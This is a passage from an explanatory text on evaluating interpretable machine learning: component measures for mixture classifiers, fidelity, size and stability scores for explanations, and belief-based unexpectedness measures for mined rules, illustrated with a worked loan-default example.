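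Fisch and colleagues suggest removing component 8 if the aim is a smaller classifier. It has the lowest uniqueness, importance and representativity of the eight components, and the highest uncertainty. But its discrimination is slightly positive, so the classifier would get three fewer sounds right without it. An analyst trying to reduce errors would remove component 3 instead, which would get three more sounds right.

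Only component 5 passes the suggested threshold of 0.1 for distinguishability, even though components 4 and 7 are fairly far from their nearest neighbours. The rules would also be hard to read because each of the two compressed attributes is a weighted mixture of the original five, so a condition such as "the first compressed attribute is low" has no plain meaning, even to a phonetician.

### How the measures relate to one another

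Fisch and colleagues also calculated Spearman's rank correlation between every pair of measures on 21 data sets. This correlation is 1 if two measures rank the components in the same order and −1 if they rank them in reverse order. On average, importance correlates at 0.55 with discrimination, 0.56 with representativity and −0.51 with uncertainty, and informativeness correlates at 0.56 with uniqueness. They report no other significant correlations. Uniqueness and discrimination are almost unrelated (−0.01), as one would expect from component 5.

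Unsurprisingly, deleting a heavy component usually damages the fit more, because it contributes more to the overall distribution. The results behind the averages also differ widely between data sets. The correlation between importance and uncertainty has a standard deviation of 0.69 across data sets, so it must have been positive on some of them.

Because so few pairs correlate, Fisch and colleagues conclude that the measures cover many different aspects of knowledge understanding. The correlations show that the measures aren't duplicates, but they can't show that any measure is related to understanding, since seven unrelated scores could all be irrelevant to it.

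### Pruning, labelling and detecting change

The measures have uses that don't require a person to read the classifier, such as pruning, the removal of unneeded components. When Fisch and colleagues pruned by importance during training, they got about the same test error and number of components as with the usual method, in fewer training steps. Pruning by uncertainty also took fewer steps, but the right threshold varied considerably between data sets.

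In their 2011 paper, Fisch and colleagues pruned a trained classifier for heart patients. They first deleted every component with a discrimination below 0.1, which reduced the model from 20 components to two. The test error stayed at 25.0%, but the model no longer described the structure of the data. They then started again and deleted only components with both low discrimination and low importance, which left seven components and the same error. Two components are enough to classify the patients, but someone who wants to know what kinds of patients there are would learn more from the seven.

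Pruning by weight alone can work on a much larger scale. In *This Probably Looks Exactly Like That*, Carmichael, Redgrave and colleagues (2024) built an image classifier called ProtoFlow, in which a neural network converts each image into numbers and a mixture classifier assigns the class. The mixture's components act as prototypes, which the network can turn back into images for people to look at. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, they removed 89.9% of the components and accuracy fell only from 69.80% to 69.63%. But components with little weight are not always expendable. On handwritten digits, removing 54.0% of all components lowered accuracy from 99.39% to 96.26%, which is about six times as many errors.

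Fisch and colleagues use uniqueness in active learning, where a program chooses which unlabelled cases a person should label next. Their program began with 40 labelled images of handwritten digits and selected 2,575 in batches of five to train a support vector machine that used a mixture model. They then looked for components with low uniqueness, which covered several digits, and refitted the mixture in those places. This roughly halved the classification error.

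They also used representativity to detect attacks on a computer network. They trained a classifier on normal traffic only, and after each new record they recomputed how well it fitted the latest 5,000 records. The fit got worse when attack records began to make up a quarter of the traffic, and recovered after the attack ended. The detector in *Detecting Novel Processes with CANDIES* (Gruhl and Sick, 2016) uses one method to find new processes in regions where earlier data were sparse and another where they were dense. In both papers "novel" means new to the model, though a security analyst may have seen the same attack many times.

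### The proposed links to subjective qualities

In 2011 Fisch and colleagues described their measures as objective but related to novelty, usefulness and understandability. In 2016 they spelled out the links:

- A very informative rule may also strike the user as highly novel.
- A rule with high uniqueness is easier to understand.
- High representativity makes the model as a whole easier to understand.
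- Importance and discrimination reflect usefulness, and uncertainty reduces it.

No users took part in the case studies, so the links are conjectures, though some are more plausible than others.

Informativeness is only weakly linked to novelty because it measures a component's distance from the classifier's other components, not from anything the user knows. A group of applicants that every loan officer recognises will score high if no other group resembles it. The score also depends on how finely the classifier divides the data. In the iris study, all seven components of one unrestricted classifier had an informativeness above 0.9, but in a classifier that divided the same flowers into three components, two of them scored only 0.68.

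Not every component describes a separate process. The review *Model-based Clustering* (2018) explains that analysts who use mixtures to find groups often consider the fitted components too fine-grained and merge them. *Latent modeling of flow cytometry cell populations* (2015) bases the decision to merge partly on the Bhattacharyya distance, which comes from the same overlap as informativeness. Low informativeness is therefore a reasonable sign that two components belong to one group, but it doesn't indicate whether anyone already knew about the group.

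The link between uniqueness and understandability is more plausible, because a rule that is nearly always right needs fewer caveats than one that is right 39% of the time. However, uniqueness doesn't depend on how long or complicated the rule is. Each component has a curve or a set of categories for every attribute, so a rule made from it has as many conditions as there are attributes. For the correlation study, Fisch and colleagues trained a classifier with 30 components on the 178 wines, which have 13 attributes. Turning each component into a rule would give 390 conditions, more than two for every wine, and all 30 rules could still have a uniqueness of 1.

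Uniqueness, representativity and distinguishability are all supposed to promote understanding, but they correlate only weakly: −0.13 between uniqueness and representativity, 0.09 between uniqueness and distinguishability, and 0.18 between representativity and distinguishability. They may capture separate aspects of understandability, but analysts who used different measures to choose rules would often choose different rules.

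People's judgements of similar rules also suggest caution. In *Looking for a good fuzzy system interpretability index*, Alonso, Magdalena and González-Rodríguez (2009) reported a web poll on the interpretability of fuzzy systems, whose rules likewise apply by degrees. The answers varied widely. The researchers concluded that a numerical index was not enough, and that an index should adapt to the problem and to the user's criteria.

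The link between discrimination and usefulness is the best supported, provided that the user's goal is accurate classification. Discrimination then directly measures how much a component contributes to that goal, and its correlations with importance (0.55) and uncertainty (−0.18) at least have the expected signs. The link can fail for other goals. The lender might lose $10,000 on a default but only $500 on turning away a good customer, so a component that prevents a few defaults can be worth more than one that prevents many needless refusals. Weighting errors by their cost would correct for this, but the score would then depend on the lender's goals and would no longer be objective in the data miners' sense.

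### Which measures suit other classifiers

Fisch and colleagues point out that their classifier is functionally equivalent to certain support vector machines, neural networks and fuzzy classifiers when all attributes are numerical. They think some of the measures could be applied to these other models, but warn that the results would have to be interpreted differently because, for example, a fuzzy rule's degree of membership is not a probability.

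Discrimination is the easiest measure to transfer. It requires only a part that someone can delete and labelled cases, so it would work for a rule in a list or a unit in a neural network.

Measuring uniqueness and importance requires a way to assign cases to parts. In a decision tree, each case ends up at one endpoint. Uniqueness is the share of cases there that belong to the predicted class, and the share of all cases that reach the endpoint can replace the mixing coefficient. *Geometric Mixture Classifier (GMC)* (Prasanth and Sharma, 2025) describes a discriminative classifier that would also allow both measures. It represents each class by several flat surfaces and doesn't model how the data are distributed, but it calculates how much each surface is responsible for a class's score on a given case. Prasanth and Sharma already use the average responsibility in training to discourage surfaces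 that rarely matter.

Distinguishability can be computed only if there is a curve for each attribute, as in fuzzy classifiers. Informativeness can be computed only if each component is a probability distribution, as in ProtoFlow. ProtoFlow's training uses a squared Hellinger distance to keep the prototypes of a class apart. Carmichael and colleagues had to rescale it because, with many attributes, the unscaled distance is close to its maximum for almost any two components. For example, if two components differ by one standard deviation on every attribute, their Hellinger distance is 0.34 with one attribute and 0.99 with thirty. With many attributes, informativeness would therefore be nearly the same for every component.

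Representativity most clearly requires a generative model, because it compares the model's overall distribution with the data. Uncertainty requires Bayesian training, so a discriminative classifier trained that way would have an uncertainty score, but a mixture classifier with a single estimate for each parameter would not. Most large neural networks have neither a representativity score nor an uncertainty score, so researchers usually score the explanations that people see.

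## Scoring an explanation by fidelity, size and stability

Researchers usually generate an explanation of a neural network after training, in a separate calculation. Such an explanation can misdescribe the model, unlike rule 1, which is part of the lender's classifier. Researchers use fidelity scores to detect these errors. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 312 papers from 2014 to 2020 that introduced explanation methods. Three quarters dealt with neural networks, and 64% explained single outputs rather than the whole model.

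In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) call an evaluation "functionally grounded" when it uses a formal definition as a stand-in for the quality of an explanation. Their other two levels involve people. Human-grounded tests give lay people simplified tasks, and application-grounded tests give experts the real task, such as diagnosing patients. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider functionally grounded evaluation most appropriate once tests with people have validated the stand-in, but they also allow it for immature methods and where experiments on people would be unethical.

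Nauta and colleagues divide the quality of an explanation into twelve properties. Six concern its content: correctness, completeness, consistency (identical inputs get identical explanations), continuity (similar inputs get similar ones), contrastivity (it shows why the model gave this output and not another) and covariate complexity (whether its features mean something to people). Compactness, composition (the format) and confidence (whether it includes probabilities) concern presentation. Context (the user's needs), coherence (agreement with what people already believe) and controllability concern the user. The common functional scores cover only some of these:

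| Score | What the researcher computes | Property |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate agreement | How often a simpler model gives the same output | Completeness |
| Perturbation test | How the output changes when features are removed | Mainly correctness |
| Localisation test | Overlap with a region known to matter | Correctness, or coherence if people chose the region |
| Size | Number of rules, conditions or features | Compactness |
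| Stability | Similarity of the explanations for similar inputs | Continuity |

"Correctness" here means fidelity, but Nauta and colleagues use "fidelity" for surrogate agreement, which they say does not measure correctness.

### Agreement with a simpler model

A surrogate is a simple model, such as a short list of rules, that someone trains to reproduce the outputs of a complicated one. If f is the classifier and g is the surrogate, then over n cases:

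Agreement = (number of cases where g(x) = f(x)) / n

Suppose the lender switches to a neural network, which labels 60 of the 1,000 applicants "will default". The surrogate has one rule, "IF the applicant missed four or more payments THEN default", and labels everyone else "will repay". The rule covers 14 applicants, 12 of whom the network also labels "will default". The models disagree about the other two and about the 48 applicants whom only the network labels "will default", so they agree on 950 of the 1,000 applicants, or 95%.

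But a loan officer who has to justify refusals cares about the 60 applicants the network would reject, and the surrogate matches the network on only 12 of them, or 20%. A surrogate that answered "will repay" for everyone would still agree with the network on 94% of applicants. Reporting agreement separately for each class is therefore much more informative.

Some researchers instead compare the accuracy of the two models. This is a worse measure of fidelity, because two models that are each right 90% of the time could make their mistakes on different cases and so disagree on 20% of all cases.

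Even perfect agreement between a surrogate and a network wouldn't show that they work the same way. If every applicant with missed payments also had a low credit score, a surrogate that used one could match a network that used the other. Nauta and colleagues cite a proof that, for any classifier, someone can build another that gives the same outputs on all the data but has arbitrarily manipulated explanations.

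### Removing features and watching the output

Perturbation tests examine the classifier itself by removing the features that the explanation ranks highest and recording how the output changes. *Learn to Rank* (2026) describes the two most popular versions for images. Deletion removes pixels in order of importance, and insertion adds them in that order to a blank image. The score is the area under the curve of the model's probability for the class, which should be small for deletion and large for insertion.

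Suppose the network gives an applicant a 90% probability of default, and an explanation ranks missed payments first, loan size second and age third. Removing them in that order lowers the probability to 40%, 30% and then 20%, and the area under the curve is 0.42. Removing them in the reverse order lowers it to 80%, 70% and then 20%, and the area is 0.68, so the first ranking scores better.

Other versions can favour different explanations of the same output. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the model's score when the researcher removes a chosen set of features, and sufficiency is the drop when the researcher keeps only that set. Infidelity compares the sizes of the feature scores with the changes that actually occur. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, constructed a model with four features that gives one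 input a score of 20. Removing a single feature lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 or 1. They then compared three explanations, using the two highest-ranked features as the chosen set:

| Feature scores | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

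Each explanation does better on one measure. The first exactly predicts the effect of removing any single feature, so its infidelity, the average squared error, is zero. But the model's score is only 1 when it is given just that explanation's top two features, because the first feature has most of its effect in combination with the others.

Shanklin and colleagues argue that these tests measure different things, rather than the same thing more or less accurately. A reader could take a list of features to mean that the output depends on them or that they are enough to produce it, and a fidelity score has to be based on one of these readings. They think the use of the explanation should determine which one where possible. US lenders, for example, must give rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed selecting those reasons by comparing the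 applicant with a reference profile that the model approves. Shanklin and colleagues find that the legal setting justifies some of the choices in that procedure but leaves others open.

Deletion also measures several properties at once. The curve falls steeply if the ranking is correct, but also if the model relies on only a few features. If deleting any of a model's ten features lowered its probability by the same amount, every ranking would produce the same curve, and a correct explanation would score no better than a random one. Nauta and colleagues recommend comparing the curve with that of a random ranking, which would at least reveal the problem.

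Most classifiers can't accept an input with missing values, so the researcher has to replace a removed feature with something, and the choice of replacement also affects the score. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, tested over 15 explanation methods on more than 2,000 photographs and found that the deletion rankings changed with the replacement for the missing pixels. They prove that this happens even for a linear model, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. If zeros replace the features, the top-ranked methods multiply each weight by the feature's value. If the researcher adds random noise instead, the top-ranked methods use the weights alone.

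For example, suppose a risk score adds 4 points per missed payment and 2 points per $10,000 borrowed, and an applicant has missed one payment and borrowed $50,000. Setting each feature to zero lowers the score by 4 points for the payment and 10 for the loan. Adding a random amount between 0 and 1 to each feature raises the score by an average of 2 points for payments and 1 for the loan, so payments now rank above the loan.

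Replacements can also produce inputs unlike the training data. Picard and colleagues found that insertion rankings were steadier than deletion rankings, but that 80% of the insertion score came from such unnatural images. *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions* (2025) points out that a classifier may even associate the replacement value with one of the classes. Retraining the classifier without the removed features avoids unfamiliar inputs, but the test then applies to a different classifier.

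### Checking against a known region

Localisation tests use data built so that only a known part of each input distinguishes the classes. The researcher measures how well the explanation picks out that part, without having to remove anything from the input. Suppose a pattern occupies 30 points of a time series, and the explanation highlights 30 points, 20 of them inside the pattern. A common score, intersection over union, divides the 20 shared points by the 40 points that are in the pattern, highlighted, or both, giving 0.5.

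The test assumes that the classifier uses the whole pattern, and Baer and colleagues caution in their user study that high accuracy doesn't guarantee this. For real photographs, researchers often compare the explanation with an outline that people have drawn around the object. Nauta and colleagues count this comparison as a test of coherence. If a classifier tells wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, an explanation that highlights the snow is correct but will score badly against an outline of the animal.

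### How far fidelity scores agree

Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, compared localisation scores with perturbation scores on eight artificial data sets. In each, the same kind of pattern was stronger or longer in one class than in the other. Localisation scores were better for the class with the stronger or longer pattern on seven data sets, while perturbation scores were better for the other class on six. Correlations between the two scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.291. Averaging over both classes would have hidden the reversal. The experiment doesn't establish which kind of score was wrong. A classifier may detect a pattern from its edges alone, and an explanation that correctly highlights only those edges would then get a lower localisation score.

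Perturbation scores can also disagree with each other. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites work by Tomsett and colleagues in which several popular fidelity metrics correlated only weakly, and the method that came first on one metric often came last on another.

More recent evidence is less discouraging. *DocXEval* (Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues, 2026) scored 13 explanation methods for models that process documents such as forms and receipts. Five kinds of fidelity metric correlated strongly with one another, and a sixth correlated moderately with them. Infidelity and monotonicity correlated with none of the others, but they hardly distinguished between the methods, because monotonicity was nearly always 0 and infidelity was almost identical for most methods. Some disagreement between metrics may therefore come from metrics that don't work in a given setting.

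However, Saifullah and colleagues used the same replacement values for all the metrics, so their results don't show that the metrics would still agree if researchers removed features in different ways. They also used those values to compute the explanations. The most faithful method overall was occlusion, which scores features by covering them up and seeing how the output changes, much as a perturbation test does.

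Researchers now optimise explanations for these scores directly. *Learn to Rank* describes an explainer trained on deletion and insertion, and *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) describes another method that targets both curves. A method's good result on the score it optimises is weak evidence of fidelity, so its results on other tests matter more. The second paper includes one such test, which finds the smallest perturbation that changes the predicted class.

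### Size and stability

Size is the easiest property to compute. For rules, researchers count the rules or their conditions. They usually measure a decision tree by the average number of questions on a path, feature scores by the number of features with a score above zero, and a counterfactual by the number of features that have to change.

Feature scores are harder to count because many can be tiny. Suppose one explanation splits importance among four features as 97%, 1%, 1% and 1%, and another gives two features 50% each. The second uses fewer features, but the first has lower entropy (0.24 bits against 1 bit), which means its importance is less widely spread. Saifullah and colleagues found that three of their four size metrics correlated moderately (0.54 to 0.66), while the fourth was almost unrelated to them. A small explanation may also leave out much of what the model does, and whether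 it is easier to understand depends on the reader.

To measure stability, researchers usually change an input slightly and compare the two explanations. Suppose the top three reasons for rejecting an applicant who earns $40,000 are missed payments, loan size and age. If the applicant earned $40,100, the top three would be missed payments, income and employment. Only one of the three reasons stays the same, so the stability, measured as the share of reasons that don't change, is 0.33.

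The comparison is fair only if the classifier's output stays nearly the same. Rule 1 treats an applicant with one missed payment differently from an applicant with two, so their explanations should differ. A method that gave every applicant the same three reasons would be perfectly stable but useless. Nauta and colleagues describe work by Adebayo and colleagues showing that some image explanations closely resemble the output of an edge detector, which does not use the classifier at all. Adebayo and colleagues proposed randomising the classifier's internal values and checking that the explanation changes. A method that fails this check is not faithful, but one that passes may still be wrong.

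An explanation method can score well on one property and badly on another. In experiments by Saifullah and colleagues, attention rollout ranked first for stability but was one of the two worst methods for size.

### How rarely researchers test people

Of the 312 papers that Nauta and colleagues reviewed, 58% included a quantitative evaluation, 33% offered only selected examples, and 22% included a study with people. Only 23% of the studies with people used experts in the field, or about 5% of all the papers.

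Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, give a much lower figure. They found 18,254 papers on explainable AI, of which 253 used phrases such as "human evaluation" or "user feedback" in the title or abstract. They read these and found that 128, or 0.7% of the total, included a test of an explanation with people. This is almost certainly an undercount, because the search terms didn't include "user study", probably the most common name for such a test. Suh and colleagues note that even if the true number were ten times higher, it would be only 7%. The 22% comes from full papers at twelve leading conferences, where such tests may be more common than in the field as a whole.

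By either count, most researchers rely on functional scores without the tests that Doshi-Velez and Kim wanted done first. *Unifying VXAI* (2025) lists 41 metrics for explanations and notes that few have a clear threshold for a good explanation. *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics* (2026) proposes that anyone publishing a metric state which property it measures, whether the evaluation involves people, and how the metric correlates with related ones.

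## Unexpectedness: how far a finding contradicts what the user believes

Unexpectedness is how far a finding contradicts what the user believes. Measuring it requires a written record of those beliefs, whereas Freitas's estimates of surprise require only the data. For example, a program could reject the pregnancy rule if it had a record of what the hospital's doctors know. The beliefs can be written as statements with probabilities, as rules, or as a single probability model of the whole data set.

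### Beliefs with probabilities

Silberschatz and Tuzhilin divide beliefs into hard and soft. A hard belief is a constraint that no evidence can change, for example that the number of students who evaluate a course can't exceed the number enrolled. A pattern that contradicts a hard belief is always interesting, because it means the data are wrong. A soft belief is one the user is willing to revise. Its degree is the probability the user gives it based on the evidence so far.

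New evidence E changes the degree of a soft belief B according to Bayes' rule:

P(B given E) = P(E given B) × P(B) / [P(E given B) × P(B) + P(E given not B) × P(not B)]

The interestingness of the evidence is the size of this change relative to the old degree, added up over all the user's soft beliefs:

Interestingness = sum of |P(B given E) − P(B)| / P(B)

In their example, the user is 85% sure that students at a university generally rate instructors higher than courses. A new report gives one instructor 5.8 and the course 5.2. The user thinks such a report has a probability of 0.62 if the belief is true and 0.42 if it is false. The degree of belief therefore rises to 0.527 / (0.527 + 0.063) = 0.893, and the report scores 0.051. If the two ratings were the other way round, the two probabilities would swap, the degree would fall to 0.793 and the score would be 0.067. (Silberschatz and Tuzhilin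 print 0.047 and 0.076. The first figure comes from rounding the new degree to 0.89, and the second is what one gets by dividing by the new degree instead of the old one.)

Contradicting evidence scores higher here because a degree of belief of 0.85 can fall further than it can rise. Silberschatz and Tuzhilin prove that contradicting evidence never scores lower than equally strong confirming evidence if the user's degree of belief is between 0.5 and 1.

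The formula's score depends, awkwardly, on how the user words the belief. If the degree of belief in "this branch has honest managers" rises from 0.1 to 0.2, the score is 1. If the user had recorded the opposite belief, its degree would fall from 0.9 to 0.8 and the same evidence would score 0.11. The method also requires two probabilities for every pairing of a belief with a possible finding, and few loan officers could supply them.

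### Rules that contradict stated beliefs

Padmanabhan and Tuzhilin, in *Unexpectedness as a Measure of Interestingness in Knowledge Discovery*, use logical contradiction instead, which they consider simpler and more practical. The user states each belief as a rule. A discovered rule "IF A THEN C" is unexpected relative to the belief "IF X THEN Y" if it meets three conditions:

1. C and Y contradict each other.
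2. A and X are both true of a large enough group of cases.
3. C is true of more than half of that group.

Suppose a loan officer believes that homeowners repay, while rule 1 predicts that applicants with missed payments default. Rule 1 covers 100 applicants, 40 of whom own their homes, and 28 of those 40 default. Rule 1 is then unexpected, because its prediction contradicts the officer's belief and is correct for 70% of a sizeable group of homeowners. If only 20 of the 40 had defaulted, rule 1 could still have been right about 80 of its 100 applicants, but it wouldn't have counted as unexpected.

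The definition assumes that someone who believes a rule expects it to hold in every large group it applies to. Users therefore have to include known exceptions in the beliefs they state. For example, someone who knows that penguins can't fly should write "IF it is a bird and not a penguin THEN it flies".

Padmanabhan and Tuzhilin contrast their definition with an earlier method that compares only the wording of rules. If the stated belief is "IF man THEN human", that method treats "IF woman THEN human" as having an unanticipated condition, although the two rules don't conflict. Their own example of an unexpected pattern is that a supermarket's shoppers leave Friday's coupons unused in 60% of weeks. This contradicts the common belief that shoppers use available coupons.

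A program can also use the officer's belief before it searches for rules. It gives the label "as expected" to homeowners who repaid and "unexpected" to those who defaulted, keeps everyone else's original label, and trains a decision tree on the new labels. The tree might show that the belief holds except for homeowners with missed payments. This would help the officer more than learning only that some homeowners default.

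A finding can be surprising even when no stated belief mentions its conditions. Wang, Jiang and Lakshmanan, in *Mining Unexpected Rules by Pushing User Dynamics*, imagine a fundraiser who believes that well-paid people donate more than $200 and film stars more than $500. In the data, people who own houses in Beverly Hills tend to donate less than $50. This rule doesn't mention salaries or film stars, so neither comparing the wording nor checking for a logical contradiction would flag it. The fundraiser would still be surprised, because rich people and film stars live in Beverly Hills.

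They solve this by having the user specify which beliefs apply to which cases, for instance by ranking the beliefs. The program then measures how far each case that fits the discovered rule violates the highest-ranked belief that applies to it. Suppose the officer ranks "homeowners repay" above "unemployed people default". Of the 80 defaulters that rule 1 covers, 28 own homes and the other 52 are unemployed, so 28 violate the officer's expectation and rule 1 has an unexpectedness of 28/80 = 0.35. If 20 of the 28 homeowners are also unemployed, reversing the ranking would leave only eight violations and lower the score to 0.10, even though the officer would still hold the same two beliefs.

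These methods also treat missing beliefs differently. Under Padmanabhan and Tuzhilin's definition, a rule is unexpected only if it contradicts a belief the user holds, so the method can miss findings that are new but contradict nothing. Wang and colleagues treat every case without an applicable belief as a complete violation. Every rule is therefore fully unexpected for a user with no recorded beliefs, and the method can show the user many facts that were already known but never written down.

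### One model of all the user's beliefs

Comparing a finding with one belief at a time misses what follows from several beliefs together. Jaroszewicz and Simovici (2004), in *Interestingness of Frequent Itemsets Using Bayesian Networks as Background Knowledge*, point out that if a user believes "IF A THEN B" and "IF B THEN C", the rule "IF A THEN C" is not interesting, but a belief-by-belief method can't detect this. They put all the beliefs into a Bayesian network, a diagram of which attributes depend on which, with a table of probabilities for each attribute. The network implies a probability for every combination of values. A combination's score is the absolute difference between its frequency in the data and the frequency the network implies. If the officer's network implies that 3% of applicants both miss payments and default, and 8% actually do, the score is 0.05. The user can then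 correct the network before the next search.

De Bie (2010), in *Maximum entropy models and subjective interestingness*, points out that it isn't always clear how to design a network that matches what someone knows, especially for people unfamiliar with the technique. De Bie instead has the user state a few expectations, such as an overall default rate, and fills in the rest using the principle of maximum entropy. Of the many probability distributions that satisfy these expectations, the program picks the one with the highest entropy, called the background distribution. This distribution leaves the data as uncertain as the expectations allow, and any other choice would add assumptions the user never made. If the officer's only stated belief is that 30% of applicants default, the background distribution gives each applicant a 30% chance of defaulting, independently of the others. The independence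 follows from the calculation and isn't an extra assumption, as *Discovering Interesting Cycles in Directed Graphs* (2019) emphasises for a similar model of networks.

The information content of a pattern is −log₂ of its probability under the background distribution. A pattern with a probability of one half carries 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1 in 1,024 carries 10 bits. For a rule that covers n cases, of which a share p belong to the class when the user expected a share q, a good approximation is:

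Information content ≈ n × [p × log₂(p/q) + (1 − p) × log₂((1 − p)/(1 − q))]

The part in square brackets is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the observed and the expected rate. For rule 1, n is 100 and p is 0.80, so the score depends on the default rate that the officer expected among applicants with missed payments:

| Expected default rate | Information content of rule 1 |
|---|---|
| 30% | 77 bits |
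| 50% | 28 bits |
| 75% | 1 bit |
| 95% | 20 bits |

Rule 1 has a lift of 2.67 for all four officers. Computed from the exact probability that at least 80 of the 100 applicants would default, its unexpectedness is about 80 bits for the officer who expected 30% to default and 3 bits for the one who expected 75%, so the approximation hardly affects the comparison.

De Bie suggests several ways to score a pattern against the background distribution. One that he considers particularly promising is to divide the pattern's information content by its description length, which represents the effort it takes to absorb the pattern. *Subjectively Interesting Subgroup Discovery on Real-valued Targets* (2017) defines description length as a constant plus an amount proportional to the number of conditions. Suppose a rule has a description length of 5 plus 5 for each condition. For the officer who expected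 30%, rule 1 scores 77/10 = 7.7. Adding two more conditions might narrow it to 60 applicants, of whom 58 default. The longer rule would carry more information, 89 bits, but would score only 89/20 = 4.5, so the program would show rule 1 first.

Bendimerad, Plantevit and colleagues (2019), in *Mining Subjectively Interesting Attributed Subgraphs*, apply the framework to a map of London to find neighbourhoods with surprisingly many or few venues of some kind. A user who knows that an area is large will expect it to have many shops, so a high count there carries less information than the same count in a small area. One of their findings is a strip around Hackney with many nightlife and food venues but few places of education. The description length depends on how many distances from landmarks are needed to pick out the area. They assume that this length matches the effort a person makes, and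 support the assumption with qualitative examples.

### What people expect of a model

People also have expectations about the classifier itself, including what it will output and which parts of the input it relies on. Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022) measured both in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*. They showed 41 people 89 photographs, with two possible labels for each, and asked which label an image classifier had chosen. The participants picked the true label 73% of the time, although the researchers had selected the photographs so that the classifier mislabeled 59 of them. This suggests that people expect a classifier to label images as they would themselves.

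Another 46 people did the same task with a saliency map, which highlights the parts of the photograph that most influenced the classifier. The map raised the share of correct predictions by 14 percentage points when the classifier was wrong and lowered it by about 3 points when the classifier was right. The average gain was 8 points, but the map made predictions worse for 33 of the 89 photographs. The classifier got most of the photographs wrong, which would be unusual in practice. If the same effects held for a classifier that was right 90% of the time, the average benefit would be close to zero.

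Yang and colleagues explain these results with a version of Bayes' rule. Before seeing the map, a person gives each label a probability based on what they themselves see. They then compare the map with the region they would have highlighted for each label, and the closer the match, the more the map favours that label. In one trial, participants without a map thought the classifier had chosen "toaster", but the map led them to the correct answer, "quill". Suppose, using invented numbers, that someone starts at 70% for toaster and 30% for quill, and the map is six times as likely under quill. The probability of quill rises to 1.8 / (1.8 + 0.7) = 72%.

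To test the theory, the researchers had other participants outline the regions that mattered for each label. The theory's predictions correlated at 0.86 with how often people guessed the classifier's output for each photograph. Some of this correlation comes from the starting probabilities, which the researchers measured directly, but the full theory predicted the answers better than those probabilities alone.

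Other studies examine what kind of explanation people need when an output surprises them. In *'That's (not) the output I expected!'* (2021), Riveiro and Thill showed 181 participants the outputs of a text classifier and compared factual explanations, which give the reasons for an output, with counterfactual ones, which give the reasons for that output rather than another. They predicted that factual explanations would suit expected outputs and that counterfactual ones would suit unexpected outputs. The results supported only the first prediction. Neither kind seemed appropriate for unexpected outputs, though the counterfactual explanations contained some of what people needed.

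Riveiro and Thill (2022), in *The challenges of providing explanations of AI systems*, then asked people which explanation they would prefer. When the output matched their expectations, most wanted no explanation. They agreed less about unexpected outputs, but asked for mechanistic explanations, which describe how the system works, somewhat more often than other kinds. Riveiro concludes in a later set of slides, *Explainable AI*, that no single strategy is best when the output is unexpected. Knowing that a user is surprised therefore helps in deciding when to explain, but not in choosing which explanation to give.

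An explanation can address the surprise directly. *Explaining Decision-Tree Predictions by Addressing Potential Conflicts between Predictions and Plausible Expectations* (Maruf, Zukerman and colleagues, 2021) does this for a decision tree that decides which children a nursery should accept. Children who already have good childcare are much more likely to go on the waiting list than to get priority (54% against 11%), but the tree predicts priority for one such child. The explanation first states that the waiting list would be expected, then says that among children of average health whose parents have challenging jobs, those with good childcare almost always get priority. The plain version of the explanation gives only the path through the tree.

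Participants guessed the class, saw the tree's prediction and then rated both explanations from 1 to 5. When the prediction contradicted their guess, they rated the longer explanation 3.61 for understandability and the plain one 2.66. When it matched, the gap was smaller, 3.61 against 3.20. In a second experiment, about customers leaving a telephone company, the longer explanation made people more willing to act on the prediction only when it contradicted their guess. These results are self-reported. The explanations that addressed a conflict were also about twice as long, so length may account for some of the difference. Participants had also seen the percentages on which the supposed expectation was based, and real users may not know them.

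*Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) provides stronger evidence because it tested what people could do. The explanations contrasted the AI's choice with the one a person would probably have made. In an experiment with 628 people, they improved participants' ability to decide on their own more than explanations that only justified the AI's choice, and decisions were no less accurate.

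*Finding Uncommon Ground* (2025) proposes that smart homes and household robots explain their decisions by giving each user only the facts or inferences most likely to surprise that user. This would keep explanations short, but two people who asked about the same decision could get different reasons. The paper therefore distinguishes these explanations from ones meant to make a system transparent.

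### Unstated beliefs, faulty data and confirmation

The most serious practical problem is that people don't state most of what they believe. A doctor asked to list expectations about patients would be unlikely to write "pregnant patients are female". If the only recorded belief is that 52% of the hospital's patients are women, the pregnancy rule carries about 38 bits, because that belief makes it very unlikely that all 40 pregnant patients would be women. De Bie's framework would therefore rank the rule quite highly, even though it carries 0 bits once the missing belief is added.

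*Discovering Interesting Cycles in Directed Graphs* concedes that representing all of an analyst's expectations may be impossible, and defends maximum entropy as a robust estimate based on the few the analyst states. Other researchers try to obtain more beliefs with less effort. Padmanabhan and Tuzhilin suggest that a program could learn candidate beliefs from the data and ask the user to approve them, which is easier than writing them from scratch. *A Subjective Interestingness measure for Business Intelligence explorations* (2019) describes a way to infer beliefs from what the user has already looked at. Maruf and colleagues instead work out what a reasonable person would expect from the percentages, and don't claim that their explanations address anyone's actual expectations.

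Language models offer another substitute. *AutoDiscovery* (2025) describes a system that repeatedly prompts a language model to judge whether a hypothesis is true, first without evidence and then with the results of a data analysis. The more the answers shift, the more surprising the system rates the finding. The model's training data probably included the fact that pregnant patients are female, so this approach should handle common knowledge much better than a short list of stated beliefs does, but it is a worse guide to what one loan officer has learned from 20 years at a particular branch.

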